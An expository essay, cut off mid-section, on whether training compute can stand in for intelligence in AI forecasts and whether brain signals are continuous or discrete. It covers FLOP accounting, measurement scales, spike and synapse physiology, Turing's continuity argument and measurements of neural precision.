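# Continuous brains, discrete machines, and training compute as a proxy for intelligence in AI forecasts

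## The two claims and the terms they need

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often use computation as a stand-in for intelligence. A forecaster estimates how many arithmetic operations per second would match a human brain, or how many operations went into training an AI model. The forecaster then uses that number to judge how able a machine is, or when machines will reach some level of ability. Computation is appealing partly because developers can estimate how much of it a model will need before they train it, while intelligence has no agreed unit.

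Two objections to this practice often appear together. The first is that neural processes are continuous while computers work in discrete steps, so a count of steps doesn't measure what a brain does. The second is that a machine's ability does not rise in proportion to computation, so anyone who assumes that ten times the computation gives ten times the intelligence will forecast badly.

"Continuous" here describes the underlying physical process. A continuous quantity can take any value within a range, and a process that is continuous in time can change at any moment. A discrete quantity or process has only separate values or time steps. The claim that brains are continuous is different from the claim that intelligence comes in degrees, with a mouse somewhere between a worm and a person. Neither claim implies the other, because a discrete machine can have more or less of an ability and a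 continuous process can end in an all-or-nothing result.

The objection about brains bears directly only on forecasts that use the brain as a benchmark. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites the classic examples by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who tried to predict when available computer hardware would equal the brain in some sense. Such a forecast needs one number for the brain and a trend line for hardware, and it predicts the date when the trend line will reach that number. If the number measures nothing, the date is meaningless. Carlsmith asks a slightly different question, which is how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He states that his estimates do not depend on the brain performing anything like a computer's operations. He also lists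 "the brain is analog" among the general objections to comparing brains with computers. An analog system represents a quantity by a physical magnitude that varies with it.

Plenty of compute-based reasoning never mentions the brain. One can plot past models' test scores against the computation used to train them and extend the line without knowing anything about neurons. Lawmakers also use computation to judge capability without reference to the brain. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses that threshold and uses evidence from AI models to support treating training computation as a "proxy" for capability.

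By contrast, every forecast of this family, including those that start from the brain, depends on whether computation can stand in for intelligence. Moravec and Kurzweil also needed some reason to think that a machine with the brain's computing power would have something like its abilities. As Carlsmith notes, the basic objection to their forecasts is that hardware does nothing without the right software, which may be very hard to create; both men knew this and offered further arguments. A reader can therefore reject every operation count for the brain and still trust forecasts that extend a trend in AI models, or accept the count and still deny that a machine of equal computing power would be equally intelligent.

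### Neurons and their signals

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialize in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. A typical neuron receives signals from other cells through branches called dendrites and sends signals along one long projection called the axon. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane maintain different concentrations of charged particles (ions), such as sodium and potassium, inside and outside the cell. This produces a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential. The voltage rises or falls as channels in the membrane open and close, changing the flow of ions through them.

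If the membrane potential reaches a threshold, certain channels open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump is called a spike, or action potential. It travels along the axon to the synapses, where the axon meets other cells. There the spike lets calcium into the end of the axon, and the calcium can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters into the thin gap between the two cells. The neurotransmitters drift across and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron. This opens channels there and shifts that neuron's membrane potential toward or away from its threshold.

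Neuroscientists often summarize the expected size of this shift as a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes over various timescales, depending on the history of activity in both cells and on other factors.

Both sides of the argument about continuity can find support in these terms. The membrane potential varies continuously, but researchers have traditionally treated a spike as a yes-or-no event. The brain also has signals that descriptions based on spikes and synapses leave out. Some chemicals, including the gas nitric oxide, spread through the space between cells and across their membranes, and some neurons pass electrical signals directly to each other through channels called gap junctions.

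### Counting operations

A computer stores a floating-point number as significant digits and an exponent, much as scientists write 6.02 × 10²³. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Each number has finitely many digits, so its values are discrete in the sense given above.

FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate, as speed does for distance. Writers use "FLOPs" for both, so confusion is common. Nvidia's H100, a chip used to train AI models, has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) would perform 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This total is one petaflop/s-day, the unit that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses to report its training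 runs. Estimates for the brain are usually rates and figures for training a model are totals, so comparing them requires choosing a length of time.

The exponents matter more than the digits in front of them. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10²⁵ is two orders of magnitude larger than 10²³. The base-ten logarithm counts these factors, so it is 23 for 10²³ and 25 for 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues put the growth in compute over the past decade at eight orders of magnitude, or a factor of a hundred million.

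In AI, "compute" means computation as a resource, and it comes in two kinds. Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses to adjust a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. Inference compute is the FLOP that the finished model uses to answer a query or do a task. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognizes what a photograph shows. It needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more. A brain's operations per second, if there is such a number, would therefore be a fairly direct guide to the hardware needed to *run* a comparable machine, but the compute needed to train one would have to be estimated separately.

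For language models a short formula gives the training compute. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text, counted each time the model processes them. Then

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, explains where the 6 comes from. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes 2N operations. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the computer calculates how the error would change with each parameter and with each intermediate value inside the model. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

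Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, so each training token requires 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 × 10¹² FLOP. Training on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens therefore requires 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this figure with a more detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The two results differ by only about 6 percent, mostly because the short formula omits the computation that relates each token to the others around it, which grows with the length of the text.

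One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak rate, the duration of the run and the share of the peak rate that they achieve. Meta used 16,384 H100s. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual share. At an assumed 40 percent, the cluster would deliver about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would need about 67 days for the run. Across 23 models where both methods could be used, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is small when the quantities of interest span many orders of magnitude.

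Researchers still use the rule. For instance, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies it to language models for chemistry. The rule needs care in two situations. First, when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N must count only those parameters. Second, training may include a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from how well they score. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts this stage separately. Each token of an answer requires one forward pass to generate it, another through a reference copy of the model, and then the usual training computation. At 2N for each forward pass and 6N for training, the total is about 10N per generated token instead of 6N.

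### Scales and proxies

Compute has a clear unit, but we can't tell whether ability rises "in proportion" to it unless we also know what the numbers for ability mean. The terms for this come from measurement theory, whose best-known classification of scales was proposed by the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens in 1946. Three of his four types of scale matter here, and temperature illustrates all three.

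On an *ordinal* scale, the numbers give only a ranking. A person who dips a hand into three baths can rank them as cool, warm and hot, but cannot tell whether the step from cool to warm equals the step from warm to hot.

An *interval* scale has equal steps and a zero set by convention. In Celsius, the increase from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same as the increase from 20 °C to 30 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the scale's zero is only the freezing point of water.

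A *ratio* scale has equal steps and a true zero, so multiplication also makes sense. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. The same two temperatures are about 283 and 293 kelvin, so the warmer is about 3.5 percent higher.

Compute is measured on a ratio scale, so zero FLOP means no computation and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is twice 10²⁵ FLOP. A proxy is a quantity measured in place of another, and compute could be a proxy for ability in several ways. The table uses invented ability scores.

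| Training compute (FLOP) | Ability, if the proxy is linear | Ability, if it is linear in the logarithm | Ability, if it only preserves order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10²³ | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 3 | 6 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 4 | 40 |

Ten times the compute gives ten times the ability under the linear proxy, but only one more point under the logarithmic one, however much compute the model already had. Under the logarithmic proxy, going from 1 to 2 takes an extra 9 × 10²² FLOP, and going from 3 to 4 takes a hundred times that. In the last column, more compute always goes with more ability, but the steps follow no rule, so all we can predict for 10²⁶ FLOP is a score above 40.

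These relations produce very different forecasts from the same hardware trend. If training compute grows tenfold every two years, ability also grows tenfold every two years under the linear proxy, but rises by one point every two years under the logarithmic proxy.

The objection that ability does not rise in proportion to compute applies to the linear version of the claim, but some prominent advocates of compute as a guide to ability hold the logarithmic version. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant mainly training compute, data and inference compute, so his claim covers more than training. A post on the LessWrong forum, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, defends a similar view. It argues that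 test scores plotted against the logarithm of compute trace S-shaped curves of about the same width, whereas on a linear axis the curves would be lopsided and widen as compute grows. It adds that the logarithm of effective compute (training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms) is the scale that corresponds to IQ.

The difference between a linear and a logarithmic proxy, though, depends on the ability score having meaningful intervals. If the scores are only ordinal, replacing 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the logarithmic column with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 turns it into the linear column without changing the ranking of the models.

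A forecaster who wants to know only when machines will reach human level can use a proxy that only preserves order, as long as algorithms stay fixed and someone knows how much compute human level requires. Forecasters who take that figure from biology, for example from the brain's supposed operations per second, call it a biological anchor.

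## Whether neural signals are continuous or discrete

The claim that neural processes are continuous can mean that physical quantities in the brain vary continuously, that the information they carry varies continuously, or that events in the brain can happen at any moment instead of at fixed time steps. One of these can be true without the others. For example, the number of people in a room is always a whole number but can change at any moment, so it is discrete in value and continuous in time.

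Tee and Taylor (2018), in *Is Information in the Brain Represented in Continuous or Discrete Form?*, use Morse code to distinguish a signal from the information it carries. A Morse message consists of discrete dots and dashes, although the electrical or radio wave that carries it is continuous. Similarly, a neuron's membrane potential can take any value between about −70 and +40 millivolts, but the information it carries could be either continuous or discrete.

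The voltages in a computer chip also pass through every value between low and high. A review in *The New York Review of Books* of a book by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus explained that these in-between states play no part in how a digital machine represents information. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that engineers design digital computers to ignore the analog properties of their parts. So a smoothly varying voltage doesn't by itself make a neuron different from a transistor. It also matters whether the in-between values change what happens next.

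### From membrane to synapse

A neuron's inputs arrive as small shifts in its membrane potential, typically between hundreds of microvolts and a few millivolts according to the paper *Axonal Computations*. The cell combines inputs from thousands of synapses over continuous time, as the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2025) describes in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*. A slightly larger input brings the cell slightly closer to its firing threshold, so intermediate values affect the cell at this stage.

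At the threshold the response becomes all-or-nothing. *Dynamic Control of Neurotransmitter Release by Presynaptic Potential* gives this as the reason neuroscientists call spikes digital, and describes two advantages of spikes. The axon regenerates the spike along its length, so the signal can travel far without fading. Spikes also use little energy, because the sodium that enters the cell is only about 1.3 to 2 times the theoretical minimum.

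Spikes vary somewhat in shape. Strong, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues, in *On the Application of Information Theory to Neural Spike Trains*, assume that spikes are identical, which leaves only their timing to carry information. Zbili and Debanne (2019), in *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission*, review evidence that a spike's height and width depend on the membrane potential before it. A voltage too small to trigger a spike can still spread hundreds of micrometers along the axon and change the shape of the next one. The shape affects how much calcium enters the axon's end, and so how much neurotransmitter the cell releases. *Dynamic Factors for Transmitter Release at Small Presynaptic Boutons* reports that in Purkinje cells, a type of cell in the cerebellum, rapid firing shrinks the spikes that reach the axon's end, which weakens the cell's output.

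Kaas, Nerlich and Hallermann (2023), in *What calcium channels remember*, describe another mechanism with the same result, in which small voltages put calcium channels into an intermediate state before the spike arrives. They conclude that neurons use a mix of analog and digital coding. However, the axon doesn't regenerate these small voltages, so they fade with distance and have most effect near the cell body. Treating all spikes as identical is therefore probably a better approximation for a signal that travels from one end of the brain to the other than for a short local connection.

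Spikes are discrete events, but they occur in continuous time because neurons have no common clock that fixes when they can fire. Neuroscientists have several hypotheses about how a train of spikes carries information, one of which is that the information is in the firing rate. Four spikes in a 100-millisecond window give a rate of 40 per second. The count must be a whole number, so a rate measured over one such window can only be a multiple of 10 per second. With a 500-millisecond window, the steps shrink to 2 per second. Experimenters choose the window, and nothing shows that a receiving neuron uses the same one.

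A neuron's underlying tendency to fire might vary smoothly, but researchers have to infer it, because a single spike train is compatible with more than one underlying rate. *Analog and digital codes in the brain* (2013) proposes a test for whether a given train more likely reflects a rate that drifts smoothly or one that switches between two levels. The paper checks the method on artificial spike trains for which the right answer was known.

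Another hypothesis is that neurons encode information in the time between spikes, which can vary continuously, for example from 25 to 25.3 milliseconds. Silence can also carry information, since a neuron that hasn't fired for a while may be receiving less input. *Transfer entropy in continuous time* (2016) gives a formula for the information flow between spiking neurons that accounts for both spikes and silence. The accumulated amount jumps at each spike of the receiving neuron and changes smoothly while that neuron is silent.

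At the synapse, the sending cell stores neurotransmitter in packets called vesicles. It releases a whole number of them, and that number is partly random. The release changes the receiving cell's voltage, which makes the signal continuous again.

Some neurons signal without spikes. At most synapses, a spike triggers the release of neurotransmitter, but the light-sensitive cells of the eye release an amount that varies with their voltage, according to *Antidromic Analog Signaling*. Tee and Taylor write that other neurons in the outer retina and in the first stages of hearing also use such graded potentials. Small voltages can also pass between some axons through gap junctions.

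Synaptic strength and neuromodulators act more slowly. A synapse's strength depends partly on how many receptor molecules it has, which is a whole number, but researchers usually model the strength as a continuous weight. How many different strengths a synapse can hold depends on noise. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that can change how readily many neurons fire. Their effect depends on their concentration, which can rise or fall gradually. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) counts neurotransmitter gradients among the continuous signals that brains share with analog computers.

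### The argument that the code must be discrete

Tee and Taylor, both communications engineers, accept that neural signals are continuous but argue that the information in them cannot be. They start from three requirements. The brain must send information reliably over long distances, such as from the eye to the visual cortex at the back of the head. It must be able to recall the same memory many times, and it must do both despite noise, the random disturbance that affects every electrical process.

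Suppose every value of a signal stood for a different message. An interval of 25.00001 milliseconds would then mean something different from an interval of 25.00000, and the slightest noise would change the message. They argue that the brain can avoid this only by treating a range of values as the same message. If the intended interval is 25 milliseconds and the code tolerates errors of up to 5, intervals of 21, 26 and 29 milliseconds all get through correctly.

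They support this with a calculation. Imagine a sender who can choose among M signal levels, each a distance 2d from the next. With bandwidth B (roughly, how fast the signal can change) and noise N₀, the capacity of the channel in bits per second is

C = B × log₂(1 + (M² − 1)d² / 3N₀).

To represent a continuous signal, they let the number of levels grow without limit and the distance between levels shrink to zero. They conclude that the receiver gets every message wrong and that the capacity is zero.

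The conclusion about capacity doesn't follow, because it treats infinity times zero as zero. The product depends on how fast one quantity grows while the other shrinks. If the signal has to stay between −A and A, then d = A/(M − 1). For A = 1, the term (M² − 1)d² is about 1.22 with 10 levels, 1.02 with 100 and 1.002 with 1,000. The term approaches A², so the capacity approaches B × log₂(1 + A²/3N₀). The result about errors is right, but it only means that a receiver can't recover a number with infinitely many decimal places. The receiver can still learn roughly what the number was. Maley (2018) points out in *Continuous Neural Spikes and Information Theory* that information theory has tools for continuous signals, although they work very differently from the tools for discrete ones.

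AM radio is an obvious counterexample because people can understand its continuous signal despite noise. Tee and Taylor respond that human hearing has limited precision, so small amounts of noise make no difference to the listener. They take this as evidence that hearing uses a discrete code.

But limited precision doesn't require a discrete code, as another of the paper's examples shows. People comparing weights notice a change only if it is at least about 2 percent, or 200 grams on 10 kilograms. The paper suggests that this threshold reflects the spacing of a discrete neural code. If perception had fixed levels, though, some small changes would cross a boundary and be noticeable, while larger changes within a level would go unnoticed. An imprecise continuous scale also makes small differences hard to detect, so a threshold alone doesn't show which the brain has.

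The same problem affects the paper's experimental example. A single ferret neuron had learned to pause its firing for about the length of a 200-millisecond stimulus. Over 20 trials the pauses averaged 192.5 milliseconds, with a median of 199.8, and 60 percent of them fell within 25 milliseconds of the target. The paper interprets this as one discrete message plus noise, but a neuron that used a continuous code and made random errors would produce a similar scatter. To tell the two apart, one could vary the stimulus length in small steps and see whether the pauses cluster around certain lengths or change smoothly with the stimulus.

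The paper cites a 2015 study of monkeys that offers better support. In that study, a model in which neural activity jumped between levels during a decision fitted the data better than one in which it ramped up gradually. This is evidence of a discrete process in one brain area during one kind of task, but it doesn't establish that all information in the brain must be discrete. The paper also suggests that different parts of the brain may use different numbers of levels.

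### Digital, analog, mixed or neither

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts made the best-known case for a digital brain in 1943. In their model, a neuron either fires or doesn't, its firing stands for a proposition, and networks of neurons carry out logical inferences. For example, a neuron with inputs A and B computes "A and B" if it needs both to be active to reach its threshold, and "A or B" if it needs only one. Real neurons' spikes are all-or-nothing, which is a good reason to think of neurons this way.

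The McCulloch-Pitts model also assumes fixed time steps, so two inputs either arrive in the same step or don't. Real spikes can arrive anywhere from a fraction of a millisecond to several milliseconds apart, and the voltage from the earlier one fades gradually in the meantime. Piccinini says McCulloch and Pitts themselves realized that spikes are not digital in the sense needed to encode information digitally. Their model is best understood as a simplification that keeps the threshold and leaves out most of the timing of inputs.

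The psychologist Karl Lashley took the opposite view. Tee and Taylor quote him as writing that "the brain is an analogical machine, not digital". Kenneth Craik had suggested something similar in 1943, the year of McCulloch and Pitts's paper. Graded potentials, neuromodulators and the summing of inputs in the dendrites fit Lashley's description well. A long axon fits it badly, because it carries a regenerated spike whose size depends little on the strength of the original input.

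John von Neumann, who helped design the first modern computers, found both discrete and continuous processes in the brain. He was to lecture on the subject at Yale in 1956 but fell ill, and his unfinished manuscript was published in 1958, after his death, according to the University of St Andrews' *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. The book, *The Computer & the Brain* (third edition 2012), has a section on the nervous system's digital and analog parts. The essay *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) quotes his starting point, that the nervous system looks digital at first sight because a pulse can stand for 1 and its absence for 0. But pulses can also make a muscle contract or a gland release a chemical, both of which happen by degrees, and these changes can in turn set off new pulses.

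Von Neumann also thought that neural pulses do not work like digits. In a written number, each digit's value depends on its place, so changing one digit can change the number enormously. He argued that the nervous system instead conveys information through the frequency of pulses, so losing one pulse makes little difference. This makes the signal more robust but less precise. Reading a rate to within about 1 percent takes around 100 pulses, or two and a half seconds at 40 pulses per second.

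The brain's low precision puzzled him because the computers of his day needed about twelve decimal digits. Small errors grow over a long calculation. If each step enlarges an error by only 5 percent, 425 steps enlarge it a billionfold. He inferred that the brain must reach its results in far fewer successive steps than a computer does.

In 1972, Hubert Dreyfus attacked what he called the "biological assumption", the idea that the brain processes information in discrete operations, by some biological equivalent of on/off switches. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* cites the historian Daniel Crevier, who observed that few people still believed this in the early 1970s and that nobody argued against Dreyfus on the point. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a later edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus says that whether the brain works like a computer is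 a question for neurophysiology, and that the computer model doesn't fit the facts.

The physiology supports Dreyfus about the brain's signals, since both the timing of spikes and the voltages between them vary continuously. But he also thought that, if biology was relevant at all, it counted against the possibility of producing intelligence with digital computers. That much stronger claim would need an argument that machines must work the way brains do, which doesn't follow from the finding that neurons are not switches. He treated whether the mind functions like a digital computer as a separate, harder question.

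The philosopher Corey Maley (2022) argues in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* that "analog" does not mean "continuous", though much of this debate assumes it does. He distinguishes analog from digital machines by how they represent numbers. A digital computer represents 86 by its binary digits, 1010110, with one circuit element for each digit, at five volts for a 1 and zero volts for a 0. An analog computer could represent 86 with a single element at 86 volts, so that a larger number means a larger voltage. The voltage could rise in steps and the machine would still be analog, just as a clock whose second hand ticks still shows the time by the angle of its hands.

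Maley gives the example of a moth hunted by bats. As a bat's calls get louder, a neuron in the moth's ear fires faster. At low rates the moth turns away from the sound, and at high rates it makes sudden erratic movements, such as folding its wings. By Maley's definition, the firing rate is an analog representation because it rises with loudness, even though each spike is all-or-nothing. The ferret's neuron is analog in the same sense, because the length of its pause varies with the length of the stimulus.

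Piccinini argues that neural computation is neither digital nor analog but a distinct kind. He defines a digit strictly, as a discrete state that belongs to one of finitely many types the system can reliably tell apart, and he requires digits to form strings with a definite order. Spikes don't meet this definition. They don't fall into well-defined time slots, different neurons are only more or less synchronized, and the properties that matter, rate and timing, vary by degrees. In the 1990s some researchers looked for repeating groups of three or four spikes that might have served as a code, but the patterns turned out to be statistical artifacts.

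Spike trains are also unlike the signals in a conventional analog computer, because they consist of separate events rather than one smoothly varying quantity. Maley and Piccinini agree that firing rates matter and that the brain doesn't process strings of digits. Their disagreement is partly about the word "analog", which Maley applies to any representation by magnitude and Piccinini reserves for machines of a more specific design.

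Piccinini's account also allows continuous neural signals to produce abrupt changes in behavior. Tee and Taylor argue that continuous representations can't do this, and so that neural codes are discrete. Their example is a shopper who might buy something at $1.99 but refuse it at $2.00. Piccinini accepts that people and animals sort the world into categories and choose between distinct actions, such as walking and running. But circuits of neurons can produce these sharp divisions by amplifying differences near a boundary, while the signals themselves stay graded. A spike is itself an abrupt change that occurs when a continuous quantity, the neuron's voltage, passes a threshold.

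Graded signals might still add up to a digital code at a higher level, as the continuous voltages in a chip do. Piccinini replies that this works in chips only because engineers place the parts precisely and synchronize them with a clock, and that nothing comparable has been found in the brain. This is a good reason not to assume that such a code exists, but it doesn't rule out one that no one has thought to look for.

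### What could change an operation count

Whether this affects forecasts depends on what the operation count is for. If it is meant to count steps that the brain itself carries out, Piccinini's argument is a serious problem, because he finds no digital steps to count. But Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does. For that purpose, a feature of neural signals matters only if a computer would need more operations because of it.

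Continuous voltages don't by themselves add to the operation count, and neither does calling a firing rate analog. A computer performs one floating-point operation to multiply a signal by a synaptic weight, whether the weight can take 20 values or 20,000. More precise weights take up more memory, but they add operations only if they don't fit the hardware's number format.

Graded signals matter more, because an estimate that assigns a fixed number of operations to each spike counts zero operations for a neuron that never spikes, even though cells in the retina do useful work without spiking. Such an estimate also leaves out the small voltages that change how much neurotransmitter the next spike releases. To include them, a computer would have to track the voltage between spikes, at least in the parts of the axon where it affects release. Neuromodulators probably add less to the estimate,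 because their concentrations change slowly and one value can apply to many cells.

Timing could make the largest difference. If only the average firing rate over 100 milliseconds matters, a simulation could update each neuron 10 times a second. If differences of one millisecond matter, it would need about 1,000 updates a second, and so a hundred times as many operations per neuron.

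## What noise leaves of a continuous signal, and whether a digital machine can match it

A simulation that updates each neuron 1,000 times a second still leaves out what happens between updates, and it rounds every voltage to a number the computer can store. Someone who thinks continuity matters in principle could say that no finite number of updates or digits is enough.

Turing (1950) answered this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he proposed judging machines by an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

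### Turing's argument from continuity

Turing accepted the premise, writing that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine" because a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron can greatly change the impulse that leaves it. Since a spike's size depends little on the input, the change is usually in whether and when the neuron fires. According to The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022), he had earlier implied, in a 1947 lecture, that brains are digital computing machines, and in 1948 he called them probably continuous but very similar to much discrete machinery.

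His reply uses a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyzer. Vannevar Bush and his team built the best-known one at MIT in 1931 (Bournez and Campagnolo, *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, 2009). It solved differential equations, which describe how quantities change, by connecting devices that each added up a changing quantity over time.

Some of these machines typed out their answers, so one could take part in the imitation game. Suppose the interrogator asks for π, about 3.1416. The analyzer's answer will be slightly off, and a digital computer can't predict it exactly. But the computer can choose its own answer at random, giving 3.12 with probability 0.05, 3.13 with 0.15, 3.14 with 0.55, 3.15 with 0.19 and 3.16 with 0.06. Turing thought the interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

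The reply works because the interrogator sees only the answers, and the analyzer's own answers vary. The computer's probabilities can even be slightly off. If the analyzer answered 3.14 with probability 0.56 and the computer did so with probability 0.55, the interrogator would need roughly 10,000 answers to notice. So a discrete machine can match a continuous one's behavior to within the continuous machine's own error, as long as it gives each answer about as often as the continuous machine does.

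This does not prove that a computer can imitate a brain. Turing made up the five probabilities in his example, but nobody knows the probabilities for a person's replies, which depend on everything said so far. Turing's reply also covers only behavior that an interrogator can observe, so it leaves open whether the two machines are alike inside.

It also doesn't show how much computation a match would take. Turing guessed at that separately. He would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he noted that parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He expected programming to be the main difficulty.

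### How noise limits precision

Noise makes the analyzer's answers vary. Tee and Taylor point out that noise in the brain also hides very small differences between signals, but a receiver can still learn roughly what was sent.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, worked out how much information gets through. If the noise follows a bell curve, the most that one sample (a single reading of the signal) can convey on average is

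bits per sample = ½ × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power).

Tee and Taylor use the same formula in its per-second form. A signal of bandwidth B provides 2B independent samples a second, so dividing the capacity per second by 2B gives the capacity per sample.

Power here means the average squared size of the variation, so a signal with 1,000 times the power of the noise varies about 32 times as widely. Half the base-two logarithm of 1,001 is about 4.98, so each sample conveys about 5 bits, as much as a choice among 2⁵ = 32 separate levels.

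The 32 levels are only a comparison, since the signal still varies continuously. Reaching the limit requires an ideal code that spreads each message over many samples, so a real receiver recovers less information.

Each additional bit of precision requires about four times the power ratio. A signal would need a power ratio of about 8 × 10³¹ to use all 53 significant binary digits of a standard 64-bit floating-point number. Averaging repeated readings increases precision slowly. The average of 100 readings has a hundredth of the noise power, which turns a power ratio of 1,000 into 100,000 and raises the precision from about 5 bits to 8.3, but collecting the readings takes a hundred times as long.

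A computer can therefore round a noisy signal without losing anything a receiver could have used, if the rounding error is well below the noise. Intermediate results may need a few more digits, because small errors accumulate over a long calculation.

### Measurements of synapses and spike trains

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometer block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Many synapses there sit on spines, small bulges on the dendrite, and larger spines generally have stronger synapses. The block contained 287 complete spines, whose heads varied in volume by a factor of 60.

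Occasionally one axon contacts the same dendrite at two spines. The two synapses have had the same history of activity on both sides, so they would be equally strong if that history determined strength perfectly. Bartol and colleagues found 10 such pairs in the block and added 7 from two other animals. After the researchers excluded one unusual group of three spines, the spines in a pair were nearly identical, with a typical variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 8.3 percent. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the variation was 39 percent.

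They then calculated how many sizes would fit between the smallest and largest spines if an ideal observer had to tell neighboring sizes apart 69 percent of the time. They got 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits. A stricter requirement of 76 percent gave 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

These figures describe the long-term setting of a synapse. A single spike provides much less information about that setting, because spikes often fail to release any neurotransmitter. If each spike has a 50 percent chance of causing a release, a precision of 8.3 percent requires averaging over about 145 spikes, which takes 2.4 minutes at one spike per second. If the chance is 10 percent, it requires about 1,306 spikes, or nearly 22 minutes.

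Later estimates are similar or lower. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues sorted the spines from the same block into bins as wide as the typical variation within a pair. They found 24 distinguishable sizes, with a standard error of 5.4, which is large because they measured precision from only 10 pairs. A spine's size would store 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but some are more common than others, so it stores about 4.1.

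Samavat and colleagues use the bins to measure precision and warn against confusing them with natural clusters of spine sizes. Their result therefore doesn't support Tee and Taylor's claim that the brain's code is discrete.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, got lower figures for several mammals. They combined published data on the spread of spine sizes with an estimate of molecular noise, rather than comparing matched pairs. On average, a spine's volume or surface area held 2 to 3 bits, enough for 4 to 8 distinguishable states. Spine length held 4 to 5 bits, but it is probably a poor guide to synaptic strength, since Bartol and colleagues found that a spine's neck length is unrelated to its head size.

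All of these estimates are small compared with what a computer can represent. An 8-bit number can represent 256 values, nearly ten times as many as the 26 sizes that Bartol and colleagues could distinguish.

For spike trains, the corresponding question is how precisely a spike's timing matters. Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, recorded from H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion, while an immobilized fly watched vertical stripes move at random. Using 3-millisecond time bins, they measured the total variability of the spike patterns as 157 bits per second. They then replayed the same motion repeatedly and counted the variability that remained as noise. Subtracting the noise left 78 bits per second, or 1.8 bits per spike, of information about the motion. A small set of recordings from monkey visual cortex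 gave about 2 bits per spike at 5-millisecond resolution.

Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli*, took flies outdoors and rotated them along paths modeled on real flight. The H1 neuron's spikes conveyed twice as much information when the researchers measured spike times to less than a millisecond as when they only counted spikes in 25-millisecond windows. Improving the resolution from 2 milliseconds to a fraction of a millisecond revealed nearly 30 percent more information, even though the motion changed much more slowly. Similarly, *Real time encoding of motion* reports that the information in a 30-millisecond window rose from about 2 bits to about 5 as the resolution improved from 30 milliseconds to 1.

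A simulation of H1 that kept only its firing rate would lose much of the signal, and even time steps of 1 millisecond would lose some. But the steps don't need to be infinitely fine. When Nemenman and colleagues repeated the same motion, individual spikes shifted by about a millisecond from one trial to the next, and the most regular interval they describe still varied by 0.21 milliseconds. H1 is a specialized neuron that helps control fast flight, so neurons with slower tasks may need less precise timing.

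### Infinite precision and computing power

Noise also affects what a continuous system can compute. The usual standard of comparison is the Turing machine, Turing's 1936 model of step-by-step calculation with unlimited memory. No digital computer can solve a problem that a Turing machine can't, and there are some problems that neither can solve, such as the halting problem of deciding, for any program, whether it will eventually stop.

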